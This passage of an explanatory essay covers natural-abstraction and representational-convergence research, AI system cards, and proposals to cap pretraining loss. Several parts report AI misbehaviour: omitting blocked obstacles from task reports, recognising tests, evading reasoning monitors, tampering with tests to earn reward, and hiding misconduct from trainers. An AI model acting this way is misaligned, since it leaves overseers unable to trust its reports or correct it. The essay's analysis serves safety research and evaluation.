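The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, and no ordinary test would distinguish A from B. Yet A represents trucks as closer to automobiles, and B represents them as closer to horses. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this principle and scored how close one model's representations were to a linear transformation of the other's, with 1 being a perfect match. As they lengthened the lists g(y) sixfold, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the score stayed at about 0.001.

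Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. In one training run, trucks ended up between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the representations were restricted to two numbers, which leaves little room for a sensible arrangement, and the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not especially close. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which fits the idea that larger models converge.

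A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), identified a stricter standard that does work. It compares logits, the scores f(x) · g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities, instead of the probabilities themselves. In the truck example, the logits for automobile and horse each differ by 4.6, a large gap. If two models' logits are close enough, their representations must be close to linear transformations of each other, and any concept that a linear probe can read in one must be nearly as readable in the other.

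A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits, but so loosely that the limit is useless in practice:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

Here τ is a lower limit on every probability either model assigns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

The difference has practical consequences in distillation, in which developers train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers to recognize 33 types of bird, and did so in a way that let a linear probe also read 33 attributes, such as the color of the crest. Students that minimized the KL divergence, the usual method, recognized the birds at least as well as their teachers. But probes could read the attributes from these students only slightly more accurately than guessing,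 which is right 3 percent of the time. When students were trained with a version of the logit distance instead, probes came within 17 percentage points of their accuracy on the teachers. So if a developer monitors a model with a probe and then distills the model in the usual way, the student may behave just as well, but a probe may no longer be able to read the concept being monitored.

These theorems formally cover the language models people use, which is unusual for deep learning theory. But they apply only to the last layer, and only when the models being compared have the same width and number of possible outputs. Two frontier models from different companies normally won't meet those conditions. The CIFAR-10 classifiers did meet them, but the 2025 guarantee was still too loose to rule anything out.

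### When training picks one solution

Networks with the same outputs can have very different inner layers, so something other than the outputs must explain any similarity between those layers. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) found a case where the training method causes it. They studied deep linear networks, the kind Rahimi used in his talk, with fixed linear layers added before and after the trained ones.

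Suppose such a network has to multiply each of two inputs by 4 in two steps. It could multiply the first input by 1 and then 4, and the second by 4 and then 1, or it could multiply both inputs by 2 twice. The outputs are the same, but after the first step, only the uneven solution has stretched one input relative to the other. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss are uneven in some way, so two networks could both reach that loss and still have different representations.

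In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a few random examples. If the labels contain random errors, individual examples keep pushing the weights around even at the best solution. With inputs and errors of equal size in both directions, the average squared push is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The sum is 1 + 16 + 16 + 1 = 34 for the uneven solution and 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 for the even one. Earlier research found that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately as if minimizing the loss plus a small penalty on these pushes, so it should favor the even solution.

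Ziyin and Chuang prove that any two of their networks that minimize this combined objective have the same representations at every layer, up to rotation and overall scale. The networks can differ in width and depth, and can even receive their inputs in different forms, as long as each form contains the same information. The cause of this match is none of the three that Huh and colleagues proposed, because all the competing solutions compute the same function. In this model, the same cause also makes sharpness rise during training.

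They say the result fails easily. It fails with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is routine in training large models. It also fails if each network's inputs contain information that the other's lack, if the networks learn from differently transformed labels, or if one of them stops at a poor solution. Infinitely small training steps break it by removing the random pushes, and large steps can break it because the network cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply. The proof also requires errors in the labels to be unrelated to the inputs, which is rarely true of language.

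A frontier model is nonlinear and violates several of these conditions, so if anything, the theorem gives reasons to expect imperfect agreement. The theorem is useful because it replaces a vague expectation of convergence with a mechanism that has testable consequences. For example, transforming the labels should disturb the match even though transforming the inputs does not. Nobody had confirmed this prediction when Ziyin and Chuang wrote.

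### Criticism of the program

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed review of Wentworth's program, and Wentworth agreed with much of it. They pointed out that his theorems at the time held only for infinite systems, while real minds form abstractions from finite ones. He accepted this, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The error bounds in the 2025 paper are a real advance on this problem. He also conceded that he had been overexcited in claiming that natural abstractions must be low-dimensional.

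Their objection about representation has held up better. The theorems describe what information a mind must contain but not how it stores that information, so they don't help someone looking for a concept among billions of weights. Wentworth agreed and said it had become his main topic. Nielsen's and Ziyin's results do concern the form of representations, but they come from a different line of research and don't cover which concepts are natural.

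The critics and Wentworth disagreed about the choice of variables. One can describe a cloud of particles by each particle's position, or by the center of mass and each particle's distance from it. The choice can change which information is redundant, and so which latents are natural. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favors one way of dividing up the world, because things mostly affect their immediate surroundings, and a description that mixes distant places is unnatural. The critics were not convinced, since physicists routinely use the center of mass. This is a serious problem for the theorem about Alice and Bob, which assumes that they have already agreed on X₁ and X₂. Two networks, one that receives pictures and one that receives text, do not start with that agreement.

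Redundancy may also be too strict a condition for ordinary objects. It is impossible to tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. Wentworth has acknowledged this and suggested a weaker condition, roughly that most random samples of 2 percent of the atoms should be enough to tell. The obvious formalization fails because, in some artificial cases, any 2 percent of the variables determine a hidden value but no single variable carries any information about it.

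Chan, Lang and Jenner were most worried about the lack of experiments. Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, no major test had been done. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits, and that he used experiments to find the right ideas rather than to build a defensible case. That is a reasonable way to explore, but it gives other people little reason to rely on the results. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the work in the same year, was blunter and thought the technical ideas were oversold. The mathematics has improved since then, but according to the 2026 survey of condensation, the theory still needed realistic examples, a step that comes before testing it on a large network.

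Others have objected that the theory leaves out learning. A commenter on Wentworth's *The plan 2025 update* points out that gradient descent finds solutions by small improvements, and may never find one whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. A standard example is determining whether a secret selection of a string's bits contains an odd number of ones. Two long strings of random bits could always give the same answer to this question and be otherwise unrelated. The answer would then be an exact natural latent, since either string determines it and nothing else connects them. But a network trained by gradient descent could need an impractical number of steps to discover it, so a natural latent can exist without any trained network having learned it.

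The hardest cases are the concepts that people care about most. According to the essay *The natural abstraction hypothesis*, networks develop simple representations of physical things such as trees, sometimes in a single neuron. The essay also reports that Wentworth thought it about 70 percent likely that many systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. A commenter on the 2025 update doubts this, arguing that concepts such as love and humor depend on the design of the human mind and may not be natural for an AI. The commenter also quotes Wentworth's 2023 plan, which gives much lower odds for a stronger claim. There he recalled an earlier post in which he gave a roughly 10 percent chance that ordinary training would produce an AI that pursues what people want, even though he expected the part about natural abstractions to hold up.

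One reason for the gap may be that undesirable concepts can be natural too. If "good" is a natural abstraction, "looks good but is bad" may well be another, and training a model on human approval could reinforce either.

### What a finished theory could predict

Two networks might both represent injured people as similar to one another, either because predicting human affairs well requires it or because both networks learned from the same websites. A similarity score would be the same in either case, but only the first would give us reason to expect a network trained on different data to agree with them. A finished theory would distinguish the two cases because it would specify which concepts a system must have to make given predictions.

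It would also predict where agreement should break down. In the coin example, if each batch has 10 flips instead of 1,000, it determines the bias only to within about 0.16, the redundancy error grows, and the theorem guarantees much less about what Alice and Bob have in common. By the same reasoning, minds should agree least about things that leave few independent traces in the world. Bangachev and colleagues found something like this when they compared common words with rare ones, though they attributed it to sampling error.

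Agreement can also fail because circumstances change. Wentworth and Lorell expect a phase change to make different variables natural, not just to shift the values of the old ones. For example, any small piece of a single ice crystal shows the crystal's orientation, but liquid water has no such orientation. Someone who had tested a shared concept only in liquid water couldn't foresee this new variable from their measurements, but a physicist can predict it from the structure of ice.

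For a concept such as injury, a theory would have to specify which observations carry redundant information about it, which tasks require it, and what changes in the world would cause an AI system's version to diverge from the human one. Testers would then know which situations to examine first. Existing theorems provide such an account for coins and, less formally, for gases, but not yet for a tree and its branches.

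## Safety claims about current AI systems that rest on measured trends

Without waiting for such a theory, developers use what they can measure to decide whether to train and release a model. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using one of those measurements to set limits for the whole industry.

### The evidence in a system card

A company usually publishes a safety report, called a system card, when it releases a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Much of the card describes tests in which researchers put the model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The card also covers safeguards, such as filters that block answers about weapons, and monitoring, in which people or other programs check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

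OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A fix like this can work even if nobody knows why the omissions became more common, but without knowing the cause, it is hard to predict where else they might occur.

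Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes two other findings that concern the evidence itself in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Test awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 percent of situations, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a quarter of the tests, researchers will measure 3 percent. If its successor recognizes half of them, they will measure 2 percent, even though the two models behave identically in real use. Researchers could correct for this if they knew how many tests a model recognizes and how recognition changes its behavior, but they may not be able to learn either from the model's written reasoning.

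In Anthropic's recent system cards, larger models score better on an automated measure of misalignment. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the scores as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Larger models may really be better behaved, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested makes the trend harder to interpret.

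METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in a November 2026 study listed in its *Notes*. The study found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task contains an obvious trap. Telling a test from real use is a different skill, but a model that could only recognize alignment tests could still behave well on all of them and badly elsewhere. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, removes some of the clues.

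Monitoring can catch misbehavior that tests miss, as long as a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. In August 2025, METR reported that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors. The following April, its researchers gave four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' average success at controlling their written reasoning rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent, which is still low. Monitoring may also become less effective as advanced models do more computation without writing it out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A safety claim based on the 2025 result would therefore need new evidence for each new model.

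### Loss and scaling laws

Developers have a longer record with another measurement. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Its loss is

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent to the three tokens that actually come next. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. Raising e to that power gives the model's perplexity, about 2.15, which is why researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

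Scaling laws, the curves that developers plan with but cannot explain, relate the loss to computing power, C:

loss = E + A / C^α

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since part of the text is impossible to predict. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to measurements. Suppose that E is 0.5 and that the rest of the loss halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power. A model with a loss of 0.9 would improve to 0.7, then to 0.6, then to 0.55. Each hundredfold increase lowers the loss by half as much as the one before. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

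Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators also benefited because they could track the chips and energy that companies used and roughly predict from them how large an advance to expect.

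However, forecasting a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives examples in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test data, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in writing. At about 0.76, a later model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, put it more bluntly: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

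### The break in 2026

Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

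Any plan based on the trend depends heavily on which line is used. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A developer who had planned in 2025 to have better monitoring ready before the loss reached 0.70 would have lost most of the time they expected to have.

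The old rate was unusually slow, which makes the break look sharper. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 within about a year. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lull in scaling to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. One analyst estimated that if GPT-5's pretraining had followed the old scaling trend, it would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 processors. GPT-5 instead used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor.

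On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI simply caught up by fixing its problems with pretraining, applying two years of accumulated research at once, and then using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw considers this the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

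Progress may slow once the backlog runs out if OpenAI was catching up, or speed up further if AI is increasingly doing the research. The data from the 13 models fit both explanations, so a developer cannot use the curve to predict which will happen.

Part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Models can divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses fewer, longer tokens will tend to have a higher loss per token. Suppose the total loss on a passage is 200. The average loss is 0.80 if the passage is divided into 250 tokens and 0.91 if it is divided into 220, even though the model predicts the passage equally well in both cases. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worried that the published figures do not correct for this. That change came well before 2026, so it could distort the earlier part of the curve but would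 not by itself explain the break. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone might be a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. He expects models beyond the current level to be more aware of tests and harder to audit, so the limit is meant to give developers time to improve the safety evidence that is weakening.

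On November 30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman extended the idea by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they described perplexity as their closest approximation of a model's IQ and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the models. Anews's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that they also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Common limits would let a company pause without falling behind its rivals.

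Boaz Barak, who in 2018 defended looking for car keys under the streetlight and now works at OpenAI, summarized the argument: clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss makes a better model, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. He does not think companies should race through this loop to the point where their models are too capable for them to monitor and control.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it accounts for improvements in training methods. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that. Efficient training can therefore keep a very capable model below a threshold that regulators set to cover such models.

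Companies would still have to agree on a test. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and reporting a loss of 0.819. The comparison was easy because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens. The test data would also have to be new, since OpenAI's data come from its private code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders therefore cannot verify the company's figures. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

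It is also hard to know how much a given improvement means because, as Pachocki acknowledges, nobody knows the loss's floor, E. If E is 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of what a model could still learn to predict. If E is 0.20, the same step removes only 11 percent. Even a perfect measurement would show how well a model predicts text, which is different from how accurate its answers are. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers made this point.

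### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. This can make a model much more capable, but developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

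Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost the same loss even though their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

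Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. At almost no cost, a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as capable. For example, it might move much of the code from pretraining to a later stage, which would raise the loss on a test made of code. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. OpenAI's historical figures are probably better evidence than any that companies would report under a limit, because nobody had a reason to make the old ones look bad.

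Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he believes carries a greater risk of teaching models to pursue the wrong goals. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A coding model that earns points whenever the tests pass, for instance, may learn to tamper with the tests.

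Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of perplexity and proposed combining it with other measurements. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September that, as a separate precaution, OpenAI writes explicit safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. So Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI had not proposed one. A loss threshold might still be a useful signal that a newly pretrained model needs extra scrutiny before further training.

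Kaplan would also track the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests placing outside auditors in companies and waiting before using a new model to develop its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. This would give people time to find problems that no one had predicted from benchmarks, but someone would still have to decide which models count as much more capable.

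These alternatives can also be hard to measure. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning behind the estimate.

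Whether a trend appears to change can also depend on the test. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, researchers looked for an acceleration around the arrival of models trained to reason in writing. One of their four measures, based on a set of unusual programming tasks, showed none. They suggest this is because the tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A rule based on that measure would have missed a change that a rule based on another measure would have caught, much as different similarity scores led to different conclusions about convergence.

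### Failures that researchers can already score

Building first and explaining later has worked better on faults that researchers can measure directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models whose weights anyone can download. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

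This is probably the best recent evidence for LeCun's side of the argument as it applies to safety. An agent that can check every attempt against a score does not need a theory of deception to make a model less deceptive. Agents can also try ideas much faster than people, so once someone has found and measured a fault, explaining it may no longer be the quickest way to fix it.

However, a failure is "well-characterized" only if someone has already noticed it, defined it and built a test that detects it reliably. The method cannot start on a failure nobody has thought of, and it would get little guidance from one that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes the test, training could also improve its score without changing what it does in use. Small models are probably less able than frontier models to behave differently when tested, so success with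 them is limited evidence about systems like GPT-6.2 Astra.

When there is no score, researchers have to judge which ideas are promising, and AI models are much worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labeled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would score 50 percent, plus or minus about 5. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

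## Arguments for and against resting a safety claim on measured convergence

AI models are still poor judges of safety research, so people have to assess the argument from convergence for themselves. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to help prescribe drugs. Researchers have found the direction along which the model represents injury to a patient, and have built a monitor that blocks any order scoring high on that direction. The developer now has a stronger model and wants to keep the monitor. Its argument might run:

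1. The two models' representations score as similar on a set of test inputs.
2. So the new model has the old model's concept of injury.
3. So a tool that reads or steers this concept in the old model also works in the new one.
4. So the tool will keep working in still stronger models, even under heavy optimization.
5. So the system will not injure patients.

Each step can fail even when all the earlier ones hold. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be about 99.98 percent sure of every step. If a step fails, the developer needs other evidence that the system is safe, though the failure does not itself make the system dangerous.

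### From a similarity score to a working monitor

A high convergence score is weak evidence about any single concept. If two models agree completely on 990 test inputs and not at all on the 10 that involve injuries, a measure that averages over inputs gives them 0.99. Better evidence would come from inputs that differ in injury and little else, such as a patient who is asleep and one who is unconscious. The developer would also need to subtract the score expected by chance.

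The developer can test the monitor directly on fresh cases to find out whether it works in the new model. Tools have transferred well between language models when researchers learned the translation from relevant prompts, and badly otherwise. Even when a tool transfers well, a direction that can be used to detect a concept accurately may be the wrong one for changing it.

A successful trial makes the similarity score nearly redundant. Once the monitor has caught 290 of 300 dangerous orders in the new model, it hardly matters whether the two models share 20 or 60 percent of their nearest neighbors. The score would be most useful where a direct trial is impossible, either because the model does not exist yet or because nobody can tell which of its actions are harmful. But in those cases nobody can check whether the score is a good guide, which seems to me the central difficulty with the argument.

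### Optimization and goals

Stronger systems search through more options, which can make them almost certain to encounter a rare disagreement. Suppose the new model's concept of injury matches the human one on all but one treatment plan in 10,000, and the model rates any such plan as perfectly safe and better than the others. If it compares 10 plans, the chance that they include a bad one is about 0.1 percent. If it compares 100,000, the chance is over 99.99 percent, although the two concepts agree equally well in both cases, and the model will choose a bad plan because it rates it highest. The image classifiers that labeled an apple as a toaster failed in a similar way.

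Researchers would have evidence for this step if they ran increasingly strong searches over several generations of models and found no such exceptions. The weakest part is the extrapolation from the strongest search researchers have tried to the searches a more capable system could run.

A model can also share people's concepts without sharing their goals. Two chess opponents may agree about who is ahead and whose king is exposed but want opposite results, and a player who better understands the other king's weaknesses can attack it better. Likewise, a model with an excellent concept of what people object to can use it to avoid objectionable actions or to hide them. If trainers penalize only the misconduct they notice, they reward hiding it as well as avoiding it.

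Yudkowsky makes this point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), writing that superintelligent systems will understand things perfectly well and that "their preferences are the problem". To support the final step, the developer of the hospital model would need evidence about behavior. The developer could test whether changing the injury representation changes what the model prescribes, then run trials of the whole system, including staff and other safeguards.

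### Convergence as good news

Many people still find convergence encouraging, and AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, explains why. If even very powerful AI systems use concepts that people can understand, there is no fundamental barrier to reading their thoughts and perhaps editing their goals. Researchers could locate a concept such as accepting correction from one's creator and build a goal out of it. If the model lacked that concept, they could teach it the concept with little data.

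This partly answers the chess objection. Convergence would make it easier for people to give a system good goals, although it would not supply those goals itself. According to the draft from AISafety.info, particular moral systems, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, are unlikely to be natural abstractions, although some of the ingredients of human values may be. The draft also notes that the few comparisons between people, animals and AI systems fit the hypothesis, but "we have no data for generally superhuman systems", and the theory is too undeveloped to make up for the missing data.

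The AI safety researcher davidad goes further in *Dialogue*, a debate about whether good is a natural abstraction. He proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, frontier models "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good", meaning that they came to understand it deeply. From 2016 to 2023, he took game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability. He finds the behavior of recent models much more likely on a view he held until 2012, that a system superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality.

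However, a model's concept of good could be fragile, matching people's in ordinary situations but failing elsewhere. Suppose decent behavior in everyday use is 90 percent likely if the concept is natural and 80 percent likely if it is fragile. Observing that behavior would raise someone's confidence that the concept is natural from 50 percent to only 53 percent. Decent everyday behavior can therefore be strong evidence that a model has learned some morality but weak evidence that this morality will survive pressure.

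Researchers who study natural abstractions want to know under what conditions minds must share concepts. In the early essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that a system needs summaries to predict distant events without passing around enormous amounts of detail. A system that could simulate all the low-level physics would not need summaries, but he expects no real system to be able to do this in the foreseeable future. His argument provides a condition that someone could check, which a similarity score does not. He separately considers whether human values are a natural abstraction.

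A theorem with realistic conditions could support extending conclusions about today's models to stronger ones, which measurement cannot do. But nobody has shown that two frontier models meet the conditions of the existing theorems. Even a finished theorem about concepts would not establish what goals a system has.

### Convergence that depends on circumstances

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, offers a more modest view based on evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all had to move efficiently through water. That shape also depends on having a backbone, since squid and octopuses, which have none, hunt in the same oceans but look nothing like sharks.

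According to the essay, learners that face similar pressures form similar concepts. Memory and computation are always limited, so every learner benefits from treating an apple as one object with a position and a momentum instead of tracking some 10²⁵ quantities. Other pressures affect only some learners. Visiting aliens would probably share our arithmetic and, if they lived at a similar scale, our concepts of liquids and containers. The essay predicts that they would also share concepts such as chairs and promises if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

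One would expect similar language models to agree under either this view or Wentworth's, so measuring their agreement does not settle which is right. The answer affects how much people should entrust to AI. Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, led some people to believe that training can find a general concept of good. If that concept is natural, handing decisions over to AI systems is more likely to go well, and people who keep correcting those systems might even push them towards narrower human aims. If the concept depends on particular training conditions, it may fail once people rely on it and systems optimize hard for it. Further reinforcement learning would then be more dangerous. The essay's author does not know which is true.

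Commenters questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use resources efficiently, apply to nearly every learner. If so, a convergent concept is as dependable as a natural one. But the commenter also guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction, so the essay's warning about morality would remain just as relevant even if this objection were accepted.

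Another commenter objected that whether things form a cluster depends on how one describes them. Very dark red, green and blue are close together when measured by how much red, green and blue light they contain, since all three are nearly black, but they are a third of a circle apart in hue. A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids this problem. If someone draws points from two sources and then warps the picture until no clusters are visible, the two sources are still there to recover. This is a good answer about how to define a concept, but whether a particular network will recover the sources still depends on its design and training.

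The discussion of morality was less reassuring. One reader suggested that human ideas of good evolved to suit intelligent social primates, and that intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might not share them. Another asked whether people should then expect language models to have a substantially different concept of good, and how anyone could find out before depending on them. The closest thing to a test in the comments was a proposal to train one learner on another's outputs and check whether the two generalize in the same way.

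### The world as people record it

Other critics of the stronger hypotheses attribute convergence mainly to the data. Cameras record the light people can see, and people decide what to photograph and write about. Vision and language models may agree about cars because both learned from records of how people use and describe them. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but these also come from instruments people designed for their own purposes. A model trained only on simulations of quantum physics might form concepts with no counterpart in everyday life.

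These critics also doubt that one set of concepts will work at every scale. Treating light as rays explains shadows and lenses, but it predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a coffee cup, where physicists need waves to describe the light. Concepts that describe a network well in one setting could likewise need to be replaced, not just refined, in another.

The hospital can accept this explanation. Its staff need the model's concept of injury to match the human one, whether or not that concept is natural, and human records are a sensible source for it. But the safety claim would then depend on how the developer trains its models, which can change. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward strategies that no person has described. A claim based on shared human data should therefore specify the training data and methods, and should no longer apply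 if they change substantially.

### Applying the 2017 arguments

LeCun's reasoning supports using convergence before anyone can explain it. If researchers have ten candidate monitors and time to test three, a similarity score that tends to identify good ones is useful even if no one knows why it works. At this stage, a wrong guess would lose some researchers only a few days. Waiting for a theorem would delay useful tools, much as the preference for provable methods may have delayed neural networks.

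A wrong guess in a safety claim can kill a patient. Even if LeCun is right about how to make AI more capable, that is not evidence that the same approach will make it safe. His comparison with jet airliners supports trusting a system after extensive testing, but that trust would come from the tests, and convergence would add little to it.

Under Rahimi and Recht's middle course, a developer would need more evidence than a high convergence score but would not need a finished theory. The developer would first make a falsifiable prediction, such as that monitors transfer best between the models with the most similar representations. It could test this on 20 pairs of models, using shuffled inputs as a control for the score and random directions as a control for the monitor. It would report the results separately for each type of injury, since a good average could hide a failure on overdoses.

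Researchers could train two small models identically, except that they remove most descriptions of injuries from one model's data. If the similarity score hardly changes but the monitor stops working, the score does not measure what the safety claim needs. In a similar case, accuracy collapsed on translated embeddings of medical records while the average similarity stayed almost the same. Such experiments would not settle what happens in superhuman systems, but they could replace the assumptions in the early steps with tested claims.

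### Who is looking under the streetlight

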